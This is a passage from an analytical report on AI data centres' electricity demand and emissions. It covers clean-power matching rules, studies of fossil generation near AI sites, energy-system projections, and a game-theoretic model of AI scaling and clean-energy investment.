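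The wedge is a good measure of how much a company relies on other plants, but it doesn't reliably show the company's net emissions. In the solar example, gas plants at 500 g/kWh might supply the missing 1,600 MWh and emit 800 tonnes. If the daytime surplus displaces other gas plants at 400 g/kWh, it avoids 640 tonnes, so the net increase is 160 tonnes. If the grid already has more solar power than it can use at midday, the surplus avoids nothing and the net increase is 800 tonnes. Hourly matching therefore becomes more useful as a grid adds solar and wind.

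### What the study measured

Golden and colleagues used AI model release dates as a sign of when computing was heavy. They combined a database of 3,862 data centres with hourly output from American fossil-fuel plants for 2021 to 2023. They also used wholesale prices and monthly power-quality readings from 72 utilities.

The analysis of fossil generation compared plants within 20 miles of a releasing company's AI data centres with plants elsewhere. It treated each of 19 releases as a separate experiment, so that a plant already exposed to AI demand never served as a comparison for another, and then pooled the results. It used gas prices and plant efficiency to adjust for changes in generation costs. The sample covers 35.6 million hours of plant operation, about 900,000 of them near AI data centres.

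| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Output of each nearby fossil unit, two months before release | +6.33 MWh per hour |
| Output of each nearby fossil unit, two months after release | +5.20 MWh per hour |
| Wholesale price in the most affected PJM zone | +25% |
| Power cuts for an average customer | From about 1 a year to 1.5–2 |
| Power-quality index, no on-site generation | 0.23 worse |
| Power-quality index, with on-site generation | 0.12 better |

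Each unit's output increases modestly, by 2% to 3% of the average of 218 MW. Golden and colleagues attribute the increase before release to training and the increase afterwards to inference. They calculate that the increases near a data centre totalled more than 500 GWh in some cases, about as much electricity as 47,000 American homes use in a year.

That total looks too large. 500 GWh over two months averages about 340 MW, but the chips that trained PaLM, one of the models in the sample, would have drawn only a few megawatts. Other growth at the same sites, or nearby demand unrelated to AI, could explain much of the difference.

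The comparison before release is also doubtful. The method works only if nearby and distant plants would have followed similar trends without AI, and researchers normally check this by looking for differences before the event. Golden and colleagues report that such a test found no significant difference (p = 0.32), but they also report a highly significant increase two months before release, which they attribute to training. They can't use the same period both as evidence of AI's effect and as evidence that the plants followed similar trends without it.

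The 25% price increase contradicts their formula, which divides the percentage rise in demand by the supply elasticity. They give an elasticity of 31.6 for the most affected zone, so a 25% price rise would require demand to grow by about 800%. Their baseline estimate is that AI adds 162 MW of demand to a zone, which would raise the price by only 0.05% in a zone with 10 GW of demand.

The difference in power quality between sites with and without on-site generation fits the theory, but only 87 of roughly 12,500 facilities had on-site plants. It is also weak evidence about carbon, since most planned on-site capacity would burn gas. More importantly, the regressions include no data on what clean power each company bought. Their results can suggest that fossil plants respond to AI demand, but can't establish whether annual matching caused that response or hourly matching would prevent it.

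### The case against strict hourly rules

Some critics of hourly matching want companies to count the emissions their purchases avoid. Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a non-profit group, argues for cheaper options that have more impact. Suppose a company pays an extra $40 per megawatt-hour for clean power in every hour on its own grid, where that power displaces gas generation emitting 400 g/kWh. It pays $100 for each tonne of emissions it avoids. If new solar power on a coal-heavy grid costs an extra $10 per megawatt-hour and displaces generation emitting 800 g/kWh, avoiding a tonne costs $12.50. The company would get no credit for buying that solar power under an hourly rule tied to its own grid.

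A strict rule could also reduce total purchases of clean power. If each purchase avoided 50% more emissions under the rule, a one-third drop in purchases would cancel the gain. Companies in places without hourly meters or certificates would find it hardest to comply. The GHG Protocol's proposal also doesn't require the plants to be new, so a company could meet an hourly rule by buying from existing dams and reactors without adding any clean power.

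Avoided emissions are hard to measure, however, because they depend on what developers would have built otherwise. Hourly data are easier to check. A rule that requires hourly matching also rewards storage and plants that can run at night, which cheap solar contracts do not. Respondents who support hourly matching cite modelling from Princeton, TU Berlin and the IEA.

The objections about cost are weakest for large AI companies, which have detailed electricity data and the money to buy power at any hour. Even if clean power cost an extra $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1 GW site would spend only $350 million more a year, or 4% of its total cost. A reasonable compromise would require the largest users to report hourly, exempt small ones, and ask for avoided emissions as a separate figure. This would probably improve the power AI companies buy without changing how much computing they build.

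### The clean-AI pledge at COP31

Governments have also tried to influence AI's electricity supply through the UN climate talks. On 16 November 2026, Türkiye, the host of the COP31 talks, and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's technology agency, launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* on clean AI. They asked signatories to use more low-emission power, support the reporting of AI's environmental effects and allocate the cost of grid upgrades appropriately.

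The pledge describes its aims as "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and creates no new obligations. Governments can choose to make a further commitment to "progressively require" low-emission power for AI. Signatories will review their collective progress at each annual climate conference until 2030, but there is no penalty for missing a goal. Before the launch, World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) called for stronger accountability.

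Few of the countries and companies that matter most have signed the pledge. Nine of its 90 endorsements at launch came from countries, and of those only South Korea had a large AI industry. Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse it. The United States did not attend the talks. The pledge may lead to better reporting, but it gives companies no reason to build fewer data centres.

### Sign, size and delay of the return link

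Higher carbon intensity probably reduces AI investment, but only slightly. With a carbon price of $50 a tonne, a 1% rise in carbon intensity raises the cost of computing by about 0.02%. If investment falls by the same percentage, its elasticity with respect to carbon intensity is −0.02. Local opposition adds about −0.01, based on invented figures. Climate targets and investors have not measurably added to this effect so far.

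Based on the earlier example, 1% more load raises average carbon intensity by about 0.16% in the short run where data centres use a tenth of a grid's electricity. Multiplying 0.16 by −0.03 gives a loop gain of about −0.005, a fraction of the price loop's gain, which is already negligible. If new clean plants later cause extra demand to lower average carbon intensity, the loop becomes reinforcing, with a gain of about +0.002. The United States has no national carbon price, so the gain is even smaller in most of the country.

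Carbon prices affect electricity bills almost immediately. Opposition can delay a project by months or years, and new reporting rules won't take effect before 2027. Climate targets affect the type of electricity companies buy more than the amount of computing they build. The targets can therefore create a balancing loop within the power system, in which dirtier electricity leads companies to buy more clean power. That loop could lower AI's emissions, but it doesn't include AI investment.

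## Energy-system models: AI demand as an input and as a result

Any projection of AI's emissions needs a figure for how much electricity AI will use. In most energy models this figure is exogenous, meaning the modellers choose it as an input. In a few it is endogenous, meaning the model calculates it from factors such as prices, incomes and the supply of chips. Only an endogenous figure can respond to what happens on the grid, so a model with exogenous AI demand can't contain a feedback loop that runs through AI investment.

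### How a capacity expansion model works

A capacity expansion model searches for the cheapest combination of power plants, storage and transmission lines that can meet demand over a period of years. In simplified form, it solves this problem:

minimise: Σ (annual cost of capacity × capacity) + Σ (running cost × output)

subject to, in every period:

total output = demand

output of each plant type ≤ its capacity × its availability

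Availability is the share of a plant's capacity that can run in a given period, which for solar panels at night is zero. Full models add constraints such as a reserve for emergencies, limits on how much power the lines can carry and any legal cap on emissions. The inputs are demand, plant costs, fuel prices, weather and policies. The outputs are the plants to build and close, the electricity each type generates, the total cost and the emissions. The solution also gives the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour in each period, which modellers use to estimate the wholesale price.

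Suppose a region must supply a new 1 GW data centre around the clock. One gigawatt of gas plants costs $200 million a year, plus $35 for every megawatt-hour generated. Solar panels run at full output for eight hours a day and cost nothing to run. The region needs 1 GW of gas for the nights in any case, and running on gas alone costs $507 million a year. Adding 1 GW of solar saves $102 million a year in gas generation, so the cheapest plan includes the solar farm if it costs $90 million a year but not if it costs $110 million. If gas emits 400 g/kWh, the data centre causes 2.3 million tonnes of emissions a year with the solar farm and 3.5 million without it. A tax credit could easily account for that $20 million difference in the cost of solar, and emissions are 50% higher without the solar farm.

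The same calculation works for a 2 GW data centre, with every number doubled. It can't show whether the company will build 1 GW or 2 GW, because a capacity expansion model takes AI demand as an assumption and calculates which plants would meet it.

Treating AI demand as a fixed input is a tolerable simplification where electricity is merely expensive, but a poor one where the grid cannot supply enough of it. Suppose modellers assume 10 GW of new data centres, and the resulting electricity price is 20% higher than the companies had expected. If a 1% higher price cuts AI investment by 0.2%, as in the earlier illustration, the companies would build 9.6 GW, so the input was about 4% too high. But if the grid could connect only 6 GW in time, the input was 67% too high, and the emissions estimate is probably far too high as well.

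### Where the demand figures come from

The IEA calculates data-centre demand from the number of servers in use. Spencer and Singh, the lead authors of its *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, give the formula for one server's power:

server power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

A server that draws 2 kW when idle and 10 kW at most, and is busy 60% of the time, averages 6.8 kW. The IEA then multiplies this average by power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. If that ratio is 1.3, the server accounts for 8.8 kW, or about 77 MWh a year.

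This formula doesn't include electricity prices or grid connections. The IEA's analysts use their judgment to account for bottlenecks when they estimate how many servers companies will install. Their scenarios for electricity demand range from 833 TWh (Headwinds) to 1,008 TWh (Lift-Off) in 2030, and from 942 to 1,637 TWh in 2035.

Other forecasters start from planned data centres instead of hardware. In *Powering Intelligence 2026*, Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) at EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, used state-level data on sites that are operating, under construction or announced. They project that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. That range is 60% higher than EPRI's previous one.

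If the United States uses about 4,700 TWh in 2030, EPRI's range works out to roughly 420 to 800 TWh. The IEA's Base Case has American data centres using 426 TWh, near the bottom of that range. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, since developers announce more sites than they finish, whereas server shipments reflect actual sales. Server forecasts can still be too low if chip factories expand faster than their owners expect.

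### Three American projections

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group that campaigns for clean energy, produced one of the most detailed American studies, *Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026). UCS used ReEDS, a capacity expansion model from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, and assumed that developers would complete half the capacity of announced projects and take up to five years to bring each one to full power. Rhodium Group, a research firm, modelled a faster version of the data-centre growth in its own 2025 outlook. The table compares both with EPRI's projection.

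| Study | Data-centre demand | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| UCS | 78 GW (mid) or 104 GW (high) in 2030, from 31 GW in 2023 | Power-plant CO2 in 2035 is 19% (mid) or 29% (high) above a case with no data-centre growth |
| Rhodium Group | 14% of US generation in 2030 instead of 10% | Power-sector emissions in 2035 are 6–13% above the baseline |
| EPRI | 9–17% of US electricity in 2030 | Gas provides most of the added supply under reference policies |

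The UCS percentages apply to its Current Policies scenario, which includes the 2025 cuts to tax credits for wind and solar. They amount to 229 and 342 million tonnes of CO2 a year, and they measure the difference between two possible futures, not a rise over time. With mid-level data-centre growth, power-plant emissions are only 1% higher in 2035 than in 2026, whereas without any data-centre growth they would fall by about 15%.

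UCS and Rhodium Group seem to disagree about the size of the effect because they use different starting points. UCS compares its cases with a case in which data centres stop growing. Rhodium Group's baseline has data-centre demand nearly doubling between 2024 and 2030, so its 6–13% covers only the effect of growth beyond that. The closest equivalent in the UCS study is the step from mid to high growth, which adds 113 million tonnes to a total of about 1,420 million. This 8% increase is within Rhodium Group's range.

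#### What happens before 2030

Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* finds that faster data-centre growth hardly changes which power plants exist in 2030. Developers can't get much extra capacity running in time, so existing gas and coal plants run for more hours and supply 55% to 85% of the additional electricity. By 2035 developers have had time to respond, and the outcome depends on the relative prices of gas and clean power.

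In the 2035 results, data centres take 18% of generation in the faster case and 12% in the baseline. If other customers use the same amount in both, total generation is about 7% higher in the faster case. Emissions are 6% to 13% higher, so each added kilowatt-hour has roughly 0.8 to 1.8 times the baseline's average carbon intensity. The large increase in AI demand therefore has a modest effect on the grid's average carbon intensity, changing it by between −1% and +5%, and whether it rises or falls depends on the price of gas.

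In Rhodium Group's scenario, connection queues and equipment shortages hold back new power plants up to 2030, but data centres open at the assumed rate. Data centres would need many of the same transformers, permits and connection studies, so some would probably open late. The old coal and gas plants would then run less than the scenario implies.

#### How policy changes the result

In the UCS study, policy affects emissions more than data-centre growth. Even with mid-level data-centre growth, emissions fall 33% from 2026 to 2035 if the tax credits for clean power are restored, and 48% under policies that nearly eliminate the power sector's emissions by 2050. Under Current Policies, gas and coal supply more than 60% of the added electricity for data centres in 2035. With the credits restored, wind and solar supply 60% to 70% of it between 2035 and 2050. The credits raise the power system's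 cumulative costs by $202 billion up to 2035 but lower them by $248 billion over the whole period to 2050.

Clemmer and colleagues left out the shortage and rising cost of gas turbines, which would reduce the 90 GW of new gas plants that the model adds by 2035. They also left out most of the federal government's recent actions against wind and solar, which would raise emissions. The model represents each year by a sample of periods, so it can miss a long spell of calm, dark weather.

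A model that minimises cost also can't reproduce AI companies' decisions to pay extra for speed or for clean power. The UCS model builds no new nuclear plants under Current Policies, because they cost more than the alternatives. Yet by the end of 2025, according to Spencer and Singh, data-centre companies had agreements to buy from 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW a year earlier. Many of those reactors may never open, but the agreements show that buyers aren't simply choosing the cheapest power. On-site gas is missing from the model for the same reason. According to EPRI's abstract, commitments to carbon-free energy shift its projected investment away from gas and towards low-emission plants and storage.

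### Adding up every planned gas plant

Some of the most alarming figures come from lists of projects rather than energy models. In *The Power Behind AI*, Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues (2026) at the Environmental Integrity Project, an environmental group, counted 74 gas plants that American developers plan to dedicate to data centres. They calculate that the plants could release 662 million short tons of greenhouse gases a year, which is about 600 million tonnes, or 40% of what the whole US power sector emitted in 2025.

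The total is an upper bound for the plants on the list. Where a developer had applied for an air-pollution permit, Bird and colleagues used the permit's "potential to emit", a legal maximum that assumes the plant runs as hard as it is allowed to. For the others they multiplied capacity by all 8,760 hours in the year:

annual emissions = capacity × 8,760 hours × emissions per megawatt-hour

They also assumed simple-cycle turbines, at about 600 g/kWh, unless the developer had announced something more efficient.

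At full output all year, the listed 143 GW would generate about 1,250 TWh, more than all the world's data centres would use in 2035 in the IEA's Base Case. If the plants ran at 41% to 54% of full output, the range calculated earlier for on-site plants, they would emit 250 to 320 million tonnes. Day and Chediak reported a similar BloombergNEF figure of 318 million tonnes for 99 proposed plants at industry-standard running rates.

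Many of the plants will never open. At the end of April 2026, 43 projects, with 58% of the potential emissions, had no permit application, and only four were under construction. If 30% of the capacity began operating, as has been typical of American gas proposals, potential emissions would fall to about 75 to 100 million tonnes. The net increase would be smaller still, because supplying the same data centres from the grid would also have produced emissions.

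The list also omits plants smaller than 100 MW, leaks from new pipelines, and grid plants that utilities build for data centres. Developers have announced more projects since April. The figure of 662 million tonnes is several times too high as a forecast, but plants that could emit 121 million tonnes at full output had already received final permit approval.

### A model that works out demand

In *Feeding the Machine*, Özgün, McConnell and colleagues took the opposite approach and built a model in which data-centre demand is a result. They work at DNV, a Norwegian company that advises energy businesses. Their system-dynamics model tracks stocks (quantities that accumulate) and the flows that fill or drain them.

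The model's three main stocks are the number of data centres, their computing capacity and their power capacity. All three change together when a data centre opens or closes. The model covers 1980 to 2060 and treats AI and general computing separately. It also tracks factories' capacity to make four generations of chips, each with smaller transistors than the last.

Demand comes partly from outside, through population and the number of internet users. The rest depends on quantities inside the model, including the price and quality of computing services. When the market is larger than existing capacity, companies want to build more data centres. How many they can build depends on the scarcer of two inputs:

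share of wanted data centres built = the smaller of (available power ÷ power required) and (available chips ÷ chips required)

Suppose companies want to open 100 data centres that need 20 GW and 10 million chips in total. If the grid can supply 15 GW and factories can supply 6 million chips, there is enough power for 75 data centres but only enough chips for 60, so 60 open. Another 5 GW of power would make no difference. Another 3 million chips would raise the number to only 75, because power would then be the limit.

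Özgün and colleagues describe nine feedback loops, five reinforcing and four balancing.

| Loop | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Grid expansion | Reinforcing | Rising demand leads to grid investment, which later lets more data centres open |
| Pressure build-up | Reinforcing | Shortages slow construction, so unmet demand grows and companies want to build more |
| Chip production | Reinforcing | Larger chip output lowers costs and prices, which raises demand for chips |
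| Moore's law | Reinforcing | Smaller transistors raise efficiency and profits, which pays for more data centres and more chip development |
| Quality degradation | Reinforcing | Oversupply cuts profits and then service quality, so customers pay less and the oversupply worsens |
| Capacity adjustment | Balancing | New data centres meet demand, so companies want fewer |
| Efficiency gains | Balancing | High energy costs lead companies to choose more efficient chips, which lowers those costs |
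| Economies of scale | Balancing | High construction costs lead to larger sites, which cost less per unit of computing |
| Price moderation | Balancing | Low prices attract customers, which eases competition and lets prices recover |

The pressure build-up loop is weaker than its name suggests, because extra demand during a shortage makes the queue longer without changing the rate of construction. If companies in the example wanted 200 data centres instead of 100, 60 would still open, and the share built would fall from 60% to 30%. Either the grid expansion loop or the chip production loop ends the shortage, depending on which input is scarce.

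#### Results and grid limits

In DNV's base run, which Özgün and colleagues present for North America, the energy demand of data centres more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060. Quadrupling in 35 years requires growth of about 4% a year. The IEA expects North American demand to rise from 229 to 434 TWh by 2030. If it does, demand would have to double only once more over the next 30 years to match DNV's result. Both projections could be right only if growth slows abruptly after 2030.

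DNV's base run also probably understates how far the shift to newer chips and AI computing has already gone. At the start of the run, chips with older, larger transistors make up nearly 80% of those in new AI data centres, although leading AI chips moved to much smaller transistors years ago. AI's power capacity overtakes that of general computing only in the 2040s, while the IEA expects AI-focused sites to use nearly half of all data-centre electricity by 2030.

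To test the effect of the grid, Özgün and colleagues cut the power available in the model to 50% and then 25% of its base level. From the 2030s, AI's power capacity and energy demand fell in proportion, while general computing was unaffected.

In the base run, however, the grid never limits anything. It can expand by up to 15 GW a year. If that figure is for North America, it is well above the roughly 10 GW a year that the IEA expects data centres there to add up to 2030. But a single annual total for a whole region can't represent local shortages of lines and substations. The shortage loop, which the evidence suggests is the strongest balancing loop today, has no effect on the model's headline result.

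The model leaves out renewable deployment, transmission construction and government regulation. It doesn't represent coal, gas or wind plants, so it can't calculate carbon intensity or how AI demand would change it. Electricity prices come from a separate DNV model, and a surge in data centres doesn't raise them. None of the nine loops includes lenders or investors' expectations, although most of the money for AI's recent growth has depended on them.

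#### What better chips do to energy use

In a further test of the rebound effect, the team changed how much power each chip draws. AI's energy demand changed in proportion, so there was almost no rebound, which agrees with the earlier cost calculation.

When Özgün and colleagues instead halved the computing performance of each new chip, total energy demand was drastically lower. Slower chips make all computing more expensive, and customers in the model buy much less of it. Doubling performance did not raise energy demand substantially. They don't explain this asymmetry, and the result would need checking before anyone used it to argue that faster chips are harmless.

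### AI's effect on the rest of the energy system

AI could change energy use far beyond data centres by making economies grow faster or by helping people use energy more efficiently. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%, depending on how widely people adopt AI. The IEA expects energy demand to rise by less than economic output because the gains would be mainly in office-based services and rich countries, where extra output takes relatively little energy. If AI instead led to a boom in manufacturing or construction, the same growth would require more energy.

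The IEA also estimates that existing uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035 (1 EJ is about 278 TWh), about 3% of the energy that consumers use worldwide. Industry accounts for 8 EJ of the potential savings, through measures such as adjusting furnaces and production lines in real time. The estimate assumes that companies overcome several barriers to using AI widely. Energy firms name a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Data are also scarce, and policies that make electricity data openly available cover only 10% of world consumption.

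By a rough calculation, AI could either lower or raise total energy use. Spencer and Singh put world energy consumption at around 450 EJ, so growth of 1% to 4% would add 4.5 to 18 EJ. Data centres of all kinds use another 4.3 EJ in the IEA's Base Case for 2035. If users achieved the full saving of 13.5 EJ, the net effect would range from a fall of about 5 EJ to a rise of about 9 EJ. If they achieved a third of it, AI would raise energy use even with the smallest boost to growth. The IEA considers energy policy and technology much more important for total demand than AI-driven growth.

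AI could warm the climate more by enlarging the economy than through emissions from data centres. MIT Sloan describes results from En-ROADS, a climate simulator in which the user sets the growth of AI. If AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. Emissions from AI and data centres directly add on the order of a tenth of a degree. The 25% is an assumption, and the extra warming would be smaller if the added growth used cleaner energy.

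En-ROADS and the DNV model give different results for efficiency gains. In En-ROADS, without new climate policy, cutting AI's energy intensity to a quarter barely reduces warming, which MIT Sloan attributes to rebound. But even with no rebound, the cut could prevent at most 0.075 degrees of warming, so warming in 2100 is a poor measure of whether rebound occurs, and AI's electricity use would be a better one.

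#### Clean energy, oil and gas

Estimates differ on whether AI raises or lowers emissions outside data centres. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* describes research by the Grantham Research Institute and the consultancy Systemiq. The research found that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 if people apply it effectively in power, transport and food. That reduction is 9 to 15 times the emissions the IEA projects for data centres.

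Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Maksym Chepeliev and Nathan Geldner reached the opposite conclusion by studying fossil-fuel producers. Oil and gas companies use AI to find deposits and drill more cheaply. The team added productivity gains for both fossil fuels and renewables to a model of the world economy. Common Dreams reports that emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year when both sectors benefited. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) notes that the net increase appeared in a range of scenarios.

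The first study estimates a potential that depends on deliberate and effective use, while the second estimates how markets would respond if AI made energy producers more productive. The second does not cover savings by drivers, households or farmers, and its result depends on the size of each sector's productivity gain, which nobody has measured well. The Alpines also campaign against the use of AI in oil and gas production. Their central point is still sound. Cheaper extraction lowers fuel prices and raises consumption, so an account that includes AI's help for wind farms should also include its help for oil wells.

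### Which links the models contain

Economic models can capture more of these responses than a model of the power sector alone. In *Power Hungry*, Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used the International Monetary Fund's general-equilibrium model, in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every industry, to study how data-centre growth affects electricity use, electricity prices and emissions in several countries. They still treated AI-driven growth as an input and modelled its effects on the energy system.

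The table below compares seven other models. "Input" means the modellers supplied the quantity or took it from another model, "result" means the model calculates it, and "absent" means the model leaves it out. The last four columns cover the return links, through which each factor could change the amount of AI computing that companies build or customers use.

None of the seven models includes an effect of carbon intensity on AI investment. This omission matters little, because the loop gain estimated earlier was close to zero. Their treatment of power shortages is a more serious gap. DNV's model is the only one in which a lack of power can limit AI, but it does not represent power plants, so it cannot calculate emissions. The models that do calculate emissions assume that AI's electricity demand is always met.

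Modellers could close much of this gap by running two existing models in turn. A capacity expansion model would estimate how much power could be ready each year, and a demand model would estimate how many data centres could open with it. Modellers would then put the new demand figure into the first model and repeat the process until the two models' results matched.

| Model | AI demand | Power plants | Carbon intensity | Revenue | Electricity price | Power shortage | Carbon |
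|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemmer and colleagues (UCS) | Input | Result | Result | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rhodium Group | Input | Result | Result | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Xie and colleagues | Input | Input | Input | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| *AI for AI* | Input | Result | Absent | Absent | Result | Absent | Absent |
| GCAM study | Result | Result | Result | Absent | Result | Absent | Absent |
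| GATE | Result | Absent | Absent | Result | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Özgün and colleagues (DNV) | Result | Total grid power only | Absent | Result | Input | Result | Absent |

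## A game-theoretic model of AI scaling and clean-energy investment

Running a grid model and a demand model in turn would make their results consistent, but it would leave out strategic decisions. A government may build a different amount of cheap clean power if it expects AI companies to respond to it. Gui and Dai (2026) study that interaction in *Power Couple?* using game theory, which analyses decisions where each side's best choice depends on the other's. In their game, a planner first decides how much clean electricity to set aside for AI, and a developer then decides how capable an AI model to build.

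The title refers to the popular idea that AI's demand for electricity will speed up investment in renewables. In the model, whether this happens depends mainly on how the value of a more capable AI compares with the energy it needs, and on how large the market is.

### The equations

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | AI capability, from 0 to 1, where 1 (the frontier) is the best that current methods can achieve |
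| y | Clean electricity set aside for the developer |
| k | Electricity needed at the frontier |
| α | How steeply energy needs rise with capability |
| θ | Value of frontier AI to customers |
| λ | Value elasticity: the percentage rise in value when capability rises by 1% |
| c_r, c_f | Cost per unit of clean and of fossil electricity |
| e_f | Emissions per unit of fossil electricity |
| d₀ | Carbon in the atmosphere above a safe level, before AI adds any |
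| b | Share of climate damage that frontier AI prevents |
| η | Benefit to the whole economy per dollar of the developer's profit |
| ξ | Cost to society of a tonne of emissions |
| V(y) | Yearly cost of building the clean supply |

The developer's energy use, N, and the share of it that clean power covers, β, are:

N = k × x^(1+α)

β = the smaller of y/N and 1

Profit is the value of the AI minus the electricity bill, and emissions come from the fossil share:

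profit: Π = θ × x^λ − [β × c_r + (1 − β) × c_f] × N

emissions: E = e_f × (1 − β) × N

The planner chooses y to maximise welfare:

W = η × Π − ξ × (1 − b × x) × (d₀ + E) − V(y)

The factor (1 − b × x) represents adaptation. More capable AI improves disaster forecasts and planning, so the same amount of carbon does less damage. In the model, clean power is always cheaper than fossil power, so the developer uses all the available clean power before drawing on fossil power, which is unlimited.

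Gui and Dai apply the model to four instances. The first three use data from the United States, China and the European Union, and Instance D combines the American market size with the European values for everything else. The last two rows of the table follow from the other figures and the equations.

| | A (US) | B (China) | C (EU) | D (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the frontier, θ ($ billion a year) | 109.08 | 33.65 | 19.42 | 109.08 |
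| Value elasticity, λ | 3.46 | 3.19 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Energy at the frontier, k (TWh a year) | 325.6 | 275.3 | 311.3 | 311.3 |
| Clean electricity, c_r ($ per MWh) | 50 | 48 | 65 | 65 |
| Fossil electricity, c_f ($ per MWh) | 88 | 151 | 146 | 146 |
| Fossil emissions, e_f (g/kWh) | 367 | 614 | 187 | 187 |
| Cost of emissions, ξ ($ per tonne) | 40 | 13.50 | 95 | 95 |
| Frontier profit on fossil power alone ($ billion a year) | 80 | −8 | −26 | 64 |
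| Clean share of AI's electricity | 0.6% | 72% once d₀ passes about 9 billion tonnes | 100% | 12% |

All four cases use α = 1.467, b = 0.15 and η = 1.88.

### How the developer responds to clean power

The value that the developer gets from each unit of energy is:

value per unit of energy = (θ/k) × x^(λ − 1 − α)

If λ is larger than 1 + α, an AI's value per unit of energy rises with its capability. In Instance A, an AI with half the frontier's capability needs 18% of the frontier AI's energy but has only 9% of its value. Gui and Dai call this market-led scaling. A developer that can profit at a given electricity price then profits most by building as large as possible.

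Under market-led scaling, Proposition 1 finds three ranges of developer response, depending on how much clean power is available. With very little clean power, the developer may build nothing. With more, it builds the most capable AI that clean power alone can run. Past a second threshold, it jumps to the frontier and buys fossil power to meet the rest of its electricity demand.

Instance B has all three ranges, separated by thresholds at about 11 and 198 TWh of clean power. With 150 TWh, the developer would earn $8.1 billion by using only clean power and $7.5 billion at the frontier, so it chooses the former. With 220 TWh, it would earn slightly more at the frontier. A small increase in clean power that crosses the 198 TWh threshold therefore makes energy use jump to 275 TWh and emissions rise from zero to 48 million tonnes a year.

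In Instance A, the first two ranges do not occur because the market is so valuable. Frontier AI is worth $109 billion a year, and running it entirely on fossil power costs about $29 billion, so the developer scales to the frontier even without clean power.

If λ is smaller than 1 + α, value grows more slowly than energy use, and the scaling is resource-led. The developer expands until a little more capability adds as much to the electricity bill as to the AI's value:

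θ × λ × x^(λ−1) = c × (1 + α) × k × x^α

Solving for x gives the best capability at an electricity price of c:

f(c) = [θ × λ ÷ ((1 + α) × c × k)]^(1/(1 + α − λ))

In Instance C, the term in the large brackets is 0.343 at the fossil price and 0.770 at the clean price. Raising these values to the power 1/0.487, or about 2.05, gives a capability of 0.11 on fossil power and 0.585 on clean power. Moving from fossil to clean power raises energy use from 1.4 to 83 TWh.

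| Clean power available (TWh) | Capability | Energy used (TWh) | Fossil part (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.11 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.43 | 40 | 0 |
| 83 | 0.585 | 83 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.585 | 83 | 0 |

Proposition 2 generalizes this pattern. At first, clean power only replaces fossil power. It then lets the developer expand without any fossil power, until more capability isn't worth even the price of clean power. If f(c) is above 1, the developer goes to the frontier, as in Instance D.

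The sixtyfold increase in Instance C is an extreme rebound effect, and its starting point isn't realistic. Gui and Dai measure capability by the best score on MMMU, a test that combines images and text across many university subjects. The starting capability of 0.11 means a score of 11%, which is lower than the 25% or so that guessing gets.

### How much clean power the planner provides

Clean power changes emissions in two ways. It replaces fossil power at a given level of capability (the composition effect), and it changes the level of capability and therefore energy use (the scale effect). The planner takes both effects into account.

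Once the developer is at the frontier, only the composition effect remains. The planner then adds clean power until the next unit costs as much as it is worth:

V′(y) = η × (c_f − c_r) + (1 − b) × e_f × ξ

In Instance A, replacing a megawatt-hour of fossil power is worth $84: 1.88 × $38 for the cheaper electricity and about $12 for the avoided emissions. The cost of adding one more unit of clean capacity, V′(y), is about $66 per megawatt-hour for the first terawatt-hour and rises from there. It reaches $84 at 2.1 TWh, so the planner stops there, at 0.6% of the developer's demand. The remaining fossil power causes 119 million tonnes of emissions a year.

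Under market-led scaling, Proposition 3 shows that AI produces no carbon emissions if either the frontier isn't valuable enough to justify fossil power or the last unit of clean capacity is worth its cost. Otherwise, AI runs partly on fossil power when atmospheric carbon is above a certain level, d₀. Above that level, the planner's investment stays the same however bad the climate gets.

Gui and Dai call this outcome the adaptation trap. A worse climate makes AI's help with adaptation more valuable, so the planner wants more capable AI. Under market-led scaling, the planner can get frontier AI by providing just enough clean power to trigger the jump, without paying for the rest of the power AI uses. In Instance B, when d₀ is below 9 billion tonnes, the planner provides up to about 78 TWh of clean power and AI uses no fossil power. When d₀ is above 9 billion tonnes, the planner provides 198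 TWh and the developer burns fossil fuel for another 78 TWh.

Under resource-led scaling (Proposition 4), AI causes emissions whatever the state of the climate if the frontier is profitable even on fossil power and the last unit of clean capacity costs more than it is worth. If either condition fails, AI becomes fully clean once d₀ is high enough. This is the adaptation pathway, in which the planner again wants more capable AI as the climate worsens, but the developer will expand only if electricity becomes cheaper, so the planner has to provide clean power.

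In Instance C, the planner would provide about 5.5 TWh of clean power if d₀ were zero, and provides the full 83 TWh once d₀ passes 5.3 billion tonnes. AI never uses fossil power at the supply the planner chooses. Instance D has the same value elasticity and electricity prices, but its larger market makes the frontier profitable on fossil power, and clean power covers only 12% of its electricity use. Market size can therefore matter more than the type of scaling.

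### Four extensions

#### AI that makes clean power cheaper

AI could reduce the cost of clean power, for example by helping grid operators manage wind and solar. The model represents this by changing the building cost to φ(x) × V(y), where φ falls as capability rises. If the reduction is large enough, frontier AI becomes fully clean. A smaller reduction can bring the adaptation trap forward, because it gives the planner a stronger reason to want frontier AI.

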